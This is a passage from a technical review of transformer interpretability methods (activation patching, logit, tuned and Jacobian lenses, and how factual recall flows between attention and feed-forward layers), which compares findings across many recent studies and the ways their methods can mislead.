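In a related test on GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored a clean hidden state at the subject's last token. They repeated this with the feed-forward outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. If the restored state loses its effect on the answer when these outputs are frozen, it must have worked through the feed-forward layers. States restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention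 instead did not make a similar difference. This is strong evidence that feed-forward layers process what they receive at the subject's position, but the test does not show whether they do so at the final position, where the model gives its answer.

### When restoring and freezing disagree

In some models, restoring and freezing point to different components. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied both tests to GPT-J. Restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers had a strong effect, but freezing attention changed little, so the paper concluded that attention was not important for recalling facts about the subject.

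Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found much the same pattern in a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that freezing had failed to suppress attention properly. They then set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, and in this test early attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers.

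I don't think the disagreement shows that either test is flawed. If early attention is enough to bring the answer back but the model also has another route to it, restoring will have a large effect and freezing a small one, as in the either-or circuit above. Zeroing five layers at once is harsher and could block both routes or damage the model in ways unrelated to the fact.

### Results that hold by construction

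Some patching results are the same in every standard transformer, because they follow from the architecture. After the last block, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, and the model predicts the next token from the final position alone. Restoring the final position's hidden state at that point must bring back the clean answer:

    P_patched = P_clean, so the recovery rate is 1

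Restoring any other position's hidden state there can't change the answer, because no attention layer is left to carry it to the final position:

    P_patched = P_corrupted, so the recovery rate is 0

The recovery rate at the start of the network is similarly fixed in advance. If the corruption leaves the last token of the prompt alone, that token's starting vector is the same in both runs, so restoring it changes nothing. A plot of recovery rates for the final position's hidden state must therefore begin at 0 and end at 1. Li and colleagues include hidden states in their plots, and such a curve is informative only in where it rises. The recovery rate for a single feed-forward output at the final position is not fixed in this way, so a high rate there is a real finding.

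The block equations also imply that restoring every attention output at the final position, in all blocks at once, must give a recovery rate of 1 if the last token was not corrupted. The feed-forward layers at that position get information from the rest of the prompt only through attention, so they recompute exactly their clean outputs. This matters for comparing the two kinds of layer, because recovery would be complete even if the feed-forward layers did nearly all the computation that produces the answer. Restoring every feed-forward output there does not guarantee full recovery, since the attention outputs stay corrupted.

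Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis about a whole circuit by measuring how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the routes in the hypothesis keep their original input. The hypothesis that every route matters gets the maximum score of 100% by definition, so a high score is only impressive if the hypothesis leaves out most of the model. A bad hypothesis can score below zero. They tested a standard account of how a small attention-only model continues repeated text, and its simplest version scored only 28.2%.

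### How the corruption changes the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

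Some researchers suspect that noise, besides removing information, gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. Some evidence for this comes from the task with Mary and John, where certain attention heads at the final position find the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one.

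Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that determine where these name-copying heads attend. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a word swap but only about half of it after noise, so noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism itself. They recommend swapping words where possible, although they don't say that results from noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

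The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes still give the right answer.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) argue in *V-SEAM* that adding noise to a whole photograph can also mislead, so they edited only the part the question is about, for example by turning a red object green. They discarded about 10% of the edits because the change failed or spread to the rest of the picture. They also kept only questions the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it, which avoids the problem of a tiny gap between the two runs. Li and colleagues measured recovery rates using whole-image noise, so the peaks they found might differ with edited images.

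### How the metric changes the result

Researchers usually compute recovery rates from the probability of the right answer, but many prefer to use the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers in the worked example, the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds, and the recovery rate falls from 0.5 to 0.41 for attention and from 0.3 to 0.25 for the feed-forward layer.

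Logit and probability metrics diverge because the softmax is not linear. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A component can therefore look decisive just because the probability was already at a point where small logit changes have a large effect. Accuracy is even more prone to this problem, since it changes only when the top answer changes.

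In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the choice of metric could reverse the conclusion. They compared the effect of restoring feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject with the effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last token matters more. With noise, the ratio is above 1 when measured by probability but below 1 when measured by logit difference.

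Researchers can also miss components that work against the right answer if they measure its probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the Mary and John sentences, the original answer's probability in the corrupted run was only 0.0005, so it could barely fall further. With this metric, they missed two attention heads that are known to lower the right name's score, but they found both using the logit difference.

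However, the logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damages the model in general can appear to help by lowering the wrong answer's logit. Confidence neurons still affect the logit difference, because when all the logits shrink together, the difference between any two of them shrinks too. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but suggest calculating several metrics and checking the individual logits.

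### Patching one layer or several

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single feed-forward or attention output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The peak they report at layer 17 for feed-forward layers is therefore the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses a window of five layers by default.

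If the layers in a window acted independently, the effect of restoring them together would equal the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL, using noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak from summing the separate effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

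They suggest two explanations. Restoring a whole window stops the layers inside it from adding more corrupted content, which restoring one layer doesn't do. The layers may also carry out a computation together that none of them can do alone. The researchers recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the effects of single layers are small. Li and colleagues restored one layer at a time, so their results at least apply to individual layers.

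### Components that act together

Wang and colleagues found a clear case of feed-forward layers acting jointly in GPT-2 small. Removing any one feed-forward layer after the first left the model good at completing the Mary and John sentences, but removing all of them left it unable to do the task. A researcher who tested only single layers would have concluded that the later feed-forward layers didn't matter.

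Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured such interactions directly. For each pair of components i and j, they calculated

    interaction(i, j) = effect(i and j together) − effect(i) − effect(j)

Researchers tested gender bias in GPT-2 small by inserting activations from a prompt such as "The man said that" into a run on "The nurse said that" and measuring the shift from "she" to "he". For pairs of attention heads and for pairs of feed-forward layers, they found positive and negative differences between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. If effects simply added up, this difference would be zero.

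Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impossible, so Yan and colleagues let each component be partly replaced and used gradient descent to find a set with a large joint effect. For attention heads, this worked moderately better than ranking them by their separate effects and taking the best ones. With 20% of the heads in GPT-2 XL, the joint search scored 0.563 on one bias test, compared with 0.531 for the ranking.

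The two methods also disagreed about where the important feed-forward components were. In GPT-2 medium, the ranking favoured later layers, while the joint search chose more from the first layer. This is a reason to be cautious about claims about late layers that rest on testing components one at a time, but I would not treat the joint search as correct. Replacing the components it chose multiplied the ratio of "he" to "she" by tens of millions on average, compared with about a hundred for those chosen by the ranking. An effect that large suggests the intervention pushed the model far outside its normal behaviour.

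The result also depends on what counts as one component. Yan and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a feed-forward layer's output, not a hidden unit. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 of these neurons but only 384 attention heads, and when they searched both together, nearly all the components they found were neurons. They then treated each feed-forward layer as a single component and searched for ten components that LLaMA-13B uses for simple sums with variables. They found eight attention heads and two feed-forward layers, and both layers came before all of the heads.

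## What can be read from a layer by projecting it onto words?

Patching shows how much a layer's output matters for an answer, but not what the output contains. To find that out, researchers often translate the output vector into words. The simplest way is to apply the unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this readout, the logit lens, in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. It takes the residual stream h_l after layer l and skips straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

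    LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Projecting a layer's output onto words gives the prediction the model would make if every later block added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, tries this on Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At layer 15 and just above, the top words are general continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

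Researchers can also project a single attention or feed-forward output to see which words it favours. But normalising the output separately makes the size of its logits misleading. If a feed-forward output is a fiftieth as long as the finished stream, its logits come out fifty times too large.

Direct logit attribution avoids this by using the scale of the finished vector for every component. With the common normalisation that only rescales (RMSNorm), the logit of word w splits into

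    logit(w) = Σ_c u_w · (g ⊗ c) / r

Here c runs over the embedding and every attention and feed-forward output at the final position, u_w is the unembedding's vector for w, and g is a fixed set of weights inside the normalisation. The number r is the size of the finished vector in the actual run. Because r is the same in every term, the contributions add up exactly to the model's logit. But the method assigns almost no contribution to the confidence neurons described earlier, because they work by changing r.

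### What a direct contribution leaves out

Suppose a model is answering a yes-or-no question, and a researcher splits the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" into contributions from the last block. The researcher then removes attention's output and lets the feed-forward layer recompute, with the normalisation scale still fixed:

| Contribution to "yes" minus "no" | Intact | Attention's output removed |
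|---|---|---|
| Already in the stream | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention layer | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layer | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Attention's direct effect is 0.3, a tenth of the score. Its total effect is 2.7: removing attention lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.3, because the feed-forward layer also loses nearly all of its contribution. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 57%.

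Direct logit attribution correctly identifies the feed-forward layer as the component that directly contributed most of the score, but a researcher who concluded that this layer alone determined the result would miss what else the result depended on. As with recovery rates, the total effects are not shares of the score. Removing the feed-forward layer lowers the score by 2.5, which brings the sum of the two layers' total effects to 5.2. Both effects include the 2.4 that is present only when both layers are.

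The table also doesn't show whether the feed-forward layer combined attention's output with something else or only amplified it.

### Correcting the early layers

The logit lens works best near the end of a network, because earlier layers can store the same content along directions that the unembedding doesn't read, as Lombardo and colleagues' results suggested.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a trained correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l:

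    TunedLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training adjusts the correction so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the readout more useful for finding out how early the prediction can be guessed than for finding out what a layer contains.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. For one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by first identifying Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward and "Mars" lower, because its training rewards only the final answer.

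In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector. That vector is the same for every input, so a sensible-looking prediction from an early layer may come from the lens instead of the layer. The same caution applies to Lombardo and colleagues' success with a trained correction in the first layers, because such a correction can predict some next tokens from the current token alone.

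Patchscopes, introduced by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in 2024, uses the language model itself to put a vector into words. A researcher inserts the vector into a run on a separate prompt that asks for a description, then reads what the model writes. The output can be a whole phrase, and the method needs little preparation. However, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) warn in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a plausible description may not reflect the vector, since familiar word associations can override it. The vector also passes through more layers before the model writes anything, so the description may include content that those layers computed.

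### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, replaces the trained correction with a measurement of how the model responds to small changes. If a researcher nudges the stream at layer l and position t, the final vectors at that position and later ones change slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that relates the nudge to the change. The J-lens averages it over many texts, over starting positions t, and over all positions t' from t onward:

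    J_l = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t

    JLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

The J-lens becomes the logit lens when J_l is set to the identity matrix. Unlike direct logit attribution, the J-lens includes effects that pass through later layers and effects on words the model has yet to write. But it averages these effects across many contexts, and the average can differ from the effect in the run under study.

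Gurnee and colleagues estimated the matrices from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. Backpropagation through each sequence gives the slopes for all layers. For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the stream just before the last block, because including that block sometimes added noise. The estimate doesn't seem to require much text, since a lens built from only 10 sequences beat the logit and tuned lenses in their tests.

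Those tests used six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these hidden concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six kinds, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, though that is not its purpose.

In the *J-Space* example with Gemma, the J-lens detects "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens does. The advantage is sometimes small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for words it seemed to represent but not output. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the J-lens detected such words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21.

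Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that the J-lens finds. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they swapped the stream's "spider" component for an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged. The top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

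The swap could have worked because the "spider" direction already contained some "8". A second experiment tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

### Which layers it can read

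In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent words from about layer 38 to layer 92. In these layers, the same concepts tend to stay near the top of the readout from one token to the next, and many of them are neither in the prompt nor about to be written. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through "crookedly", the top word was "orange" in a range of layers and "edly", the rest of the word being copied, in the final layers.

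An arithmetic problem shows more clearly how content builds up with depth. Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has intermediate results of 21 and 42 and an answer of 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking around layer 71, 42 did so about eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation. This is good evidence that later layers use earlier results to produce new ones. But the J-lens reads the whole residual stream, so the sequence doesn't show whether attention or feed-forward layers wrote each number.

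The switch to the next word near the end affects any claim about late accumulation, because a sharp rise in an answer's score in the last few layers may reflect the model preparing to write an answer that it worked out earlier. Gurnee and colleagues placed the boundary using the statistics of the readouts, and acknowledge that they have no principled definition of the difference between the two kinds of content.

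Before layer 38 the J-lens readouts are mostly noise, either because those layers hold little that the model could put into words or because the J-lens can't read them. One experiment suggests that something changes in the model itself around this depth. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. As they varied the proportions, the stream in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about layer 38 it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. They measured this without the J-lens, so the change is not an artefact of the J-lens, but the result doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

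### What the average keeps

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason why the J-lens fails early. Let f(h) be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions, given the vector h at some layer. A statistician could predict f(h) from h with a linear regression, whose best slope is

    W* = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

If h is Gaussian, this slope equals the average Jacobian by Stein's lemma. On this view, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's final representation. The prediction goes wrong when the remaining layers are far from linear or the vectors are far from Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the layer got closer to the output.

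They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself, especially in later layers, which fits the late switch to the next word. The others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs made hidden concepts easier to find. The average number of layer-and-position combinations with a hidden concept in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only 1% of pairs lowered the average to 16.5. The researchers also tried to separate next-word content from other concepts by removing one group of pairs, but this weakened both. They describe the work as still in progress.

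Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian argument, because the vectors inside transformers have a few extremely large values. They also point out that an average Jacobian can look very different from every Jacobian that went into it. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the lens's response into

    |J_l v| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

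where a(v) is the average size of the final change that a nudge along v produces. The other two factors run from 0 to 1. ρ_τ measures how similar the change is at different later positions, and ρ_c how similar it is in different texts. The J-lens therefore favours content with a large and consistent effect, such as the topic of a document, over content whose effect changes from word to word. A feed-forward layer could write something that matters for one answer at one position, and the J-lens might barely register it.

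The average can also make content appear too early. The toy "Paris" neuron from earlier has a slope of 2 for each input when it is active and 0 when it is not. If it is active in a tenth of contexts, the average slope is 0.2:

| Inputs present | Neuron adds to "Paris" | Average slope predicts |
|---|---|---|
| France and capital | 1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| France only | 0 | 0.2 |

The J-lens would already give "Paris" some score if applied just before this neuron's layer, even though the neuron had not yet written it. A word in the readout can therefore reflect what later layers usually do with the vector. This is why Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of when the two kinds of swap take effect is important.

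### How attention and feed-forward layers use these directions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the weights of feed-forward layers treat J-lens directions differently from others. They gave each layer a single direction as input and divided the length of its output by the length for a typical random direction. For J-lens directions, this ratio was about 1 before the readable band, rose to about 10 within it, and fell again in the last layers. For the directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout.

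Feed-forward layers respond unusually strongly to content that the J-lens can read. But the length of a layer's output doesn't show whether the layer strengthened the same concept or wrote a different one, and a real input contains many directions at once. The strong response is also partly a result of the method, because the J-lens favours directions that later layers amplify, as Ostrow and colleagues' formula shows.

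Gurnee and colleagues sorted directions from sparse autoencoders into six equal groups by how closely they matched a few J-lens directions. They then found the direction that best matched each neuron's input pattern. If closeness to the J-lens made no difference, each group would get 17% of the neurons. At the peak, the closest group got 42% and the most distant got 6%. The tendency to match the closest group was strongest in the early part of the readable band for input patterns, and in the late part for the vectors that neurons add.

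The top 1% of attention heads, ranked by how strongly they carry J-lens directions without mixing them up, were concentrated in the first half of the band. Switching them off left 67% of the top 25 J-lens words in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after switching off the same number of random heads. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

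Together these measurements suggest that attention heads spread content between positions in the first half of the band, many feed-forward neurons read it around the same depth, and other neurons write more of it later. That is close to the claim that later feed-forward layers build on what attention delivered. But most of the evidence comes from weights, which show what a layer is set up to respond to, not whether a particular answer took this route. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have not identified what causes content to enter the form that the J-lens reads.

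### Readable, used and missing

A word can appear in the J-lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the direction for the language's name with that of another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language. With the same swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. The language's name was about equally common in the readouts for both tasks.

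The model can also use content that the J-lens doesn't show. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at about the right width, which requires tracking the length of each line. Almost no numbers appeared in the readouts while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats its J-lens readouts as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

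The readable part of the stream is small. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the stream, but they can still have a large effect. In one experiment, the part of a concept's vector along J-lens directions held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector.

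Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and even a good one is only a list of words. It might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Finding the words for both an object in a photograph and the property being asked about therefore isn't enough to show that the layer has combined them.

### Concepts longer than one token

All of these lenses except Patchscopes score single tokens, but many concepts take several. For "photosynthesis", the J-lens's best match was the fragment "phot". To handle whole words, Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens, which collects passages that lead up to a chosen word and averages the stream just before the word would appear. It can only look for words on a list prepared in advance, and their list had about 12,700 entries. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the answer too early.

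Gong and colleagues use a fragment as a clue to a whole phrase. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but the intermediate step should be "black hole", and the J-lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24. Their Concept Lens has the model complete such fragments using the original prompt, then computes a direction for each completed phrase and compares it with the vector from layer 24.

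The researchers tested the method on 2,400 prompts in each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden concept was in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when the clues came from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when they came from another token-level lens, called the R-lens. With the template lens, the figure was 21.7%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate was between 80.2% and 98.8%, so finding the phrase is harder than recognising it.

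The completion step has a weakness similar to that of Patchscopes, because the model's input includes the original prompt and the model could produce "black hole" from that text. The scoring step reduces this problem by comparing each phrase with the vector, regardless of how likely the model was to generate the phrase. Swapping the resulting directions also moved the model's answers towards those that fit the new concept.

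### Image tokens

The logit lens has a further problem with images, because an image token doesn't stand for any particular word. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should instead compare image tokens with the language model's internal vectors for words in context. They ran about three million image captions through each model and stored the vectors for every word at several layers. They then described each image token using the words that belonged to the five most similar stored vectors.

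GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the marked part of the image or was otherwise related to the picture. The researchers checked the judge against human ratings of 1,020 cases and found substantial agreement. Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers they studied, the share of image tokens with a fitting description depended heavily on the method:

| Comparison | Image tokens with a fitting description |
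|---|---|
| Unembedding (logit lens) | 24% |
| Input embeddings | 32% |
| Words in context (LatentLens) | 68% |

The LatentLens figure may be somewhat too high. All the method's candidate words come from image captions, so even a poor match is more likely to name something visible than a random vocabulary entry is. The logit lens often returns fragments of words, which are unlikely to fit any picture.

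With the logit lens, few image tokens were interpretable in the early layers of most models, and the share rose steeply later. With LatentLens, a majority were interpretable at every layer in every model. Image tokens entering the language model were most similar to text vectors from its middle layers, around 8 to 16, which helps explain why comparing them with the input or output vocabulary works badly. A researcher who relied on the logit lens could therefore wrongly conclude that late layers create image content that was already present when the tokens entered the language model.

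## When a model recalls a fact, which layers supply the answer?

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", a language model must move information about the landmark from "Tower", where the name ends, to "of", the final position. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers used patching, knockout and vocabulary readouts to work out how this happens. In their account, feed-forward layers do much of their work at "Tower", before attention carries anything about the landmark to the final position.

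### Enriching the subject

The word "Tower" alone doesn't identify the landmark, so attention first has to bring "Eiffel" to its position. Feed-forward layers in the early and middle blocks then add what the model associates with the landmark, such as "Paris", "France" and "iron". In later blocks, attention at the final position extracts the item that answers the prompt from the resulting vector.

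Meng and colleagues supplied the first evidence on this question in 2022. They traced 1,000 facts through the 48 blocks of GPT-2 XL by adding noise to the subject's name, then restoring selected activations from a run without noise. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention had the larger effect.

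"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the middle feed-forward layers each add remembered properties of the fact's subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the total to the final position. The paper also conjectures that any middle layer could hold any fact, so it tries to change facts by editing just one layer. Whether causal tracing, the method it uses to find the layers involved in recall, also predicts where editing works is a separate question.

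Geva and colleagues examined the enriched vector in their 2023 study of recall, using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary, took the top 50 words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose in deeper layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero at this position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

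Their knockout tests also showed that the relation ("is in the city of") reaches the final position before the subject does. Stopping the final position from attending to the words outside the subject cut the right answer's probability by 35–45%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

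To find which layers then produce the answer, they projected every attention and feed-forward output at the final position onto the vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention output had the model's answer as its top word in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. This test misses outputs that raise the answer's score without ranking it first, but the results suggest that attention was the main source of the answer at this stage.

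Attention also did more than copy the most prominent word. When an attention output ranked the answer first, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link the subject directly to the answer, so attention seems to store some facts too.

For prompts like this one, the rule that attention gathers information and feed-forward layers then build on it describes what happens at "Tower" better than what happens at "of". At "Tower", attention gathers the parts of the name and feed-forward layers build on them. A second round of attention then moves the result to "of", the final position. Claims about what late feed-forward layers do there need separate evidence.

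### The handoff in newer models

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows information moving from the subject to the final position in Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers. The paper's tool displays the residual stream as a grid of tokens and layers, and lets a user replace any vector and rerun the layers above it. In one example, the model gets some sample questions about capitals and then "Russia". At any layer up to 21, replacing the vector at "Russia" with the one from a prompt about Japan changes the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the same replacement has no effect, because the needed information has already reached later tokens. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff.

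Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found the same switch in four other models, using prompts about capitals, languages, past tenses, plurals and similar items. Replacing the vector at the subject changed the answer 90–100% of the time in early layers and 2–4% in late ones. Replacing the vector at the final position did the reverse, rising from about 2% to 88–97%. The layers where the two methods changed places, with Gemma's added, are:

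| Model | Layers | Handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 20–22 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 24–26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 32 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 34 | 21–22 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, only about four layers remain after the handoff, so few feed-forward layers are left to build an answer from the subject at the final position.

In all four of Agarwal's models, the relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the subject. He moved the final position's vector from a prompt about Japan's language into one about France's capital. Doing this at the middle layers often made the model answer "French", which combines the relation from the first prompt with the country from the second. At the layer where this happened most often in each model, it happened 79–86% of the time.

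The handoff is narrow even in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words and whose attention runs in both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that restoring the subject's vector in such a model recovered 70–90% of the effect through most of the network, until the masked position took over at around layers 25 to 28. The paper attributes the narrow band to two-way attention, but Gemma's handoff is about as abrupt, and its attention runs only backwards. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced two diffusion models and two ordinary ones. All four had an early feed-forward site at the subject's last token and a late attention site where the answer appears.

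The main dispute is over the early layers. Choe and colleagues tested 17 models and argued that early attention matters more than feed-forward layers in Qwen models. They also froze the layers where each kind of effect was most concentrated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezing the feed-forward layers removed 84% of the restored effect, while freezing attention removed 8%. When they set five layers to zero instead, early attention also mattered in Llama-3.2-3B, so the model family can't be the whole explanation. Some of this attention may just be combining the parts of the subject's name. Choe and colleagues mention how models split names into tokens as a possible cause, but they don't settle the question.

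None of these handoff results show what attention delivers. Replacing the final position's whole vector would change the answer whether the vector already contained "Paris" or contained only "Eiffel Tower" and later feed-forward layers looked up the city.

### Several routes to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, did find late feed-forward layers contributing to recall, though not by looking up the fact. They studied Pythia-2.8b with direct logit attribution and split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from. With prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution at the final position:

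- Subject heads read the landmark and promote things connected with it, such as "France" or "Paris". They do this whatever the prompt asks, so on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads read "country" and promote many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read both and promote both sets of words, favouring the right answer.
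- Feed-forward layers promote many countries, much as the relation heads do.

"France" scores highest because it is in both sets. Similarly, "Paris" could score highest in the earlier toy example without a neuron that combined the two clues.

Taken together, the feed-forward layers in this study promoted the right answer less than they promoted other members of its category, and the words they promoted hardly changed from one subject to another. They help by raising countries above words like "iron", but other parts of the model select France.

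Meng and colleagues' tracing could not have detected this contribution because they added noise only to the subject. That noise does not change a feed-forward output that depends only on "country of". The logit difference between France and Spain would not show the contribution either, since the layer raises both logits. The choice of comparison can therefore make late feed-forward layers look less important than they are.

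Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which leaves out effects through later layers. Their set of facts was small and handwritten, and they say they studied only part of what the feed-forward layers do.

### When the answer depends on the year

Late feed-forward layers have a larger role when the prompt adds a condition, such as a year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020, where it is Juventus.

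The year influenced the answer by two routes. In the first, which extends the enrichment account to dates, the subject's tokens attended to the year in the early and middle layers, so the vector at "Ronaldo" already favoured the right club before the final position attended to it. In the second, the final position attended directly to the year from the middle layers onward.

To test the second route, Niwa and colleagues took the part of attention's output that came from the year's own token. At every layer, they moved the difference in this part between the 2010 and 2020 runs into the other run. This restored 37% to 49% of the logit gap between the two clubs. When they froze the feed-forward outputs at the final position, it restored at most 1%.

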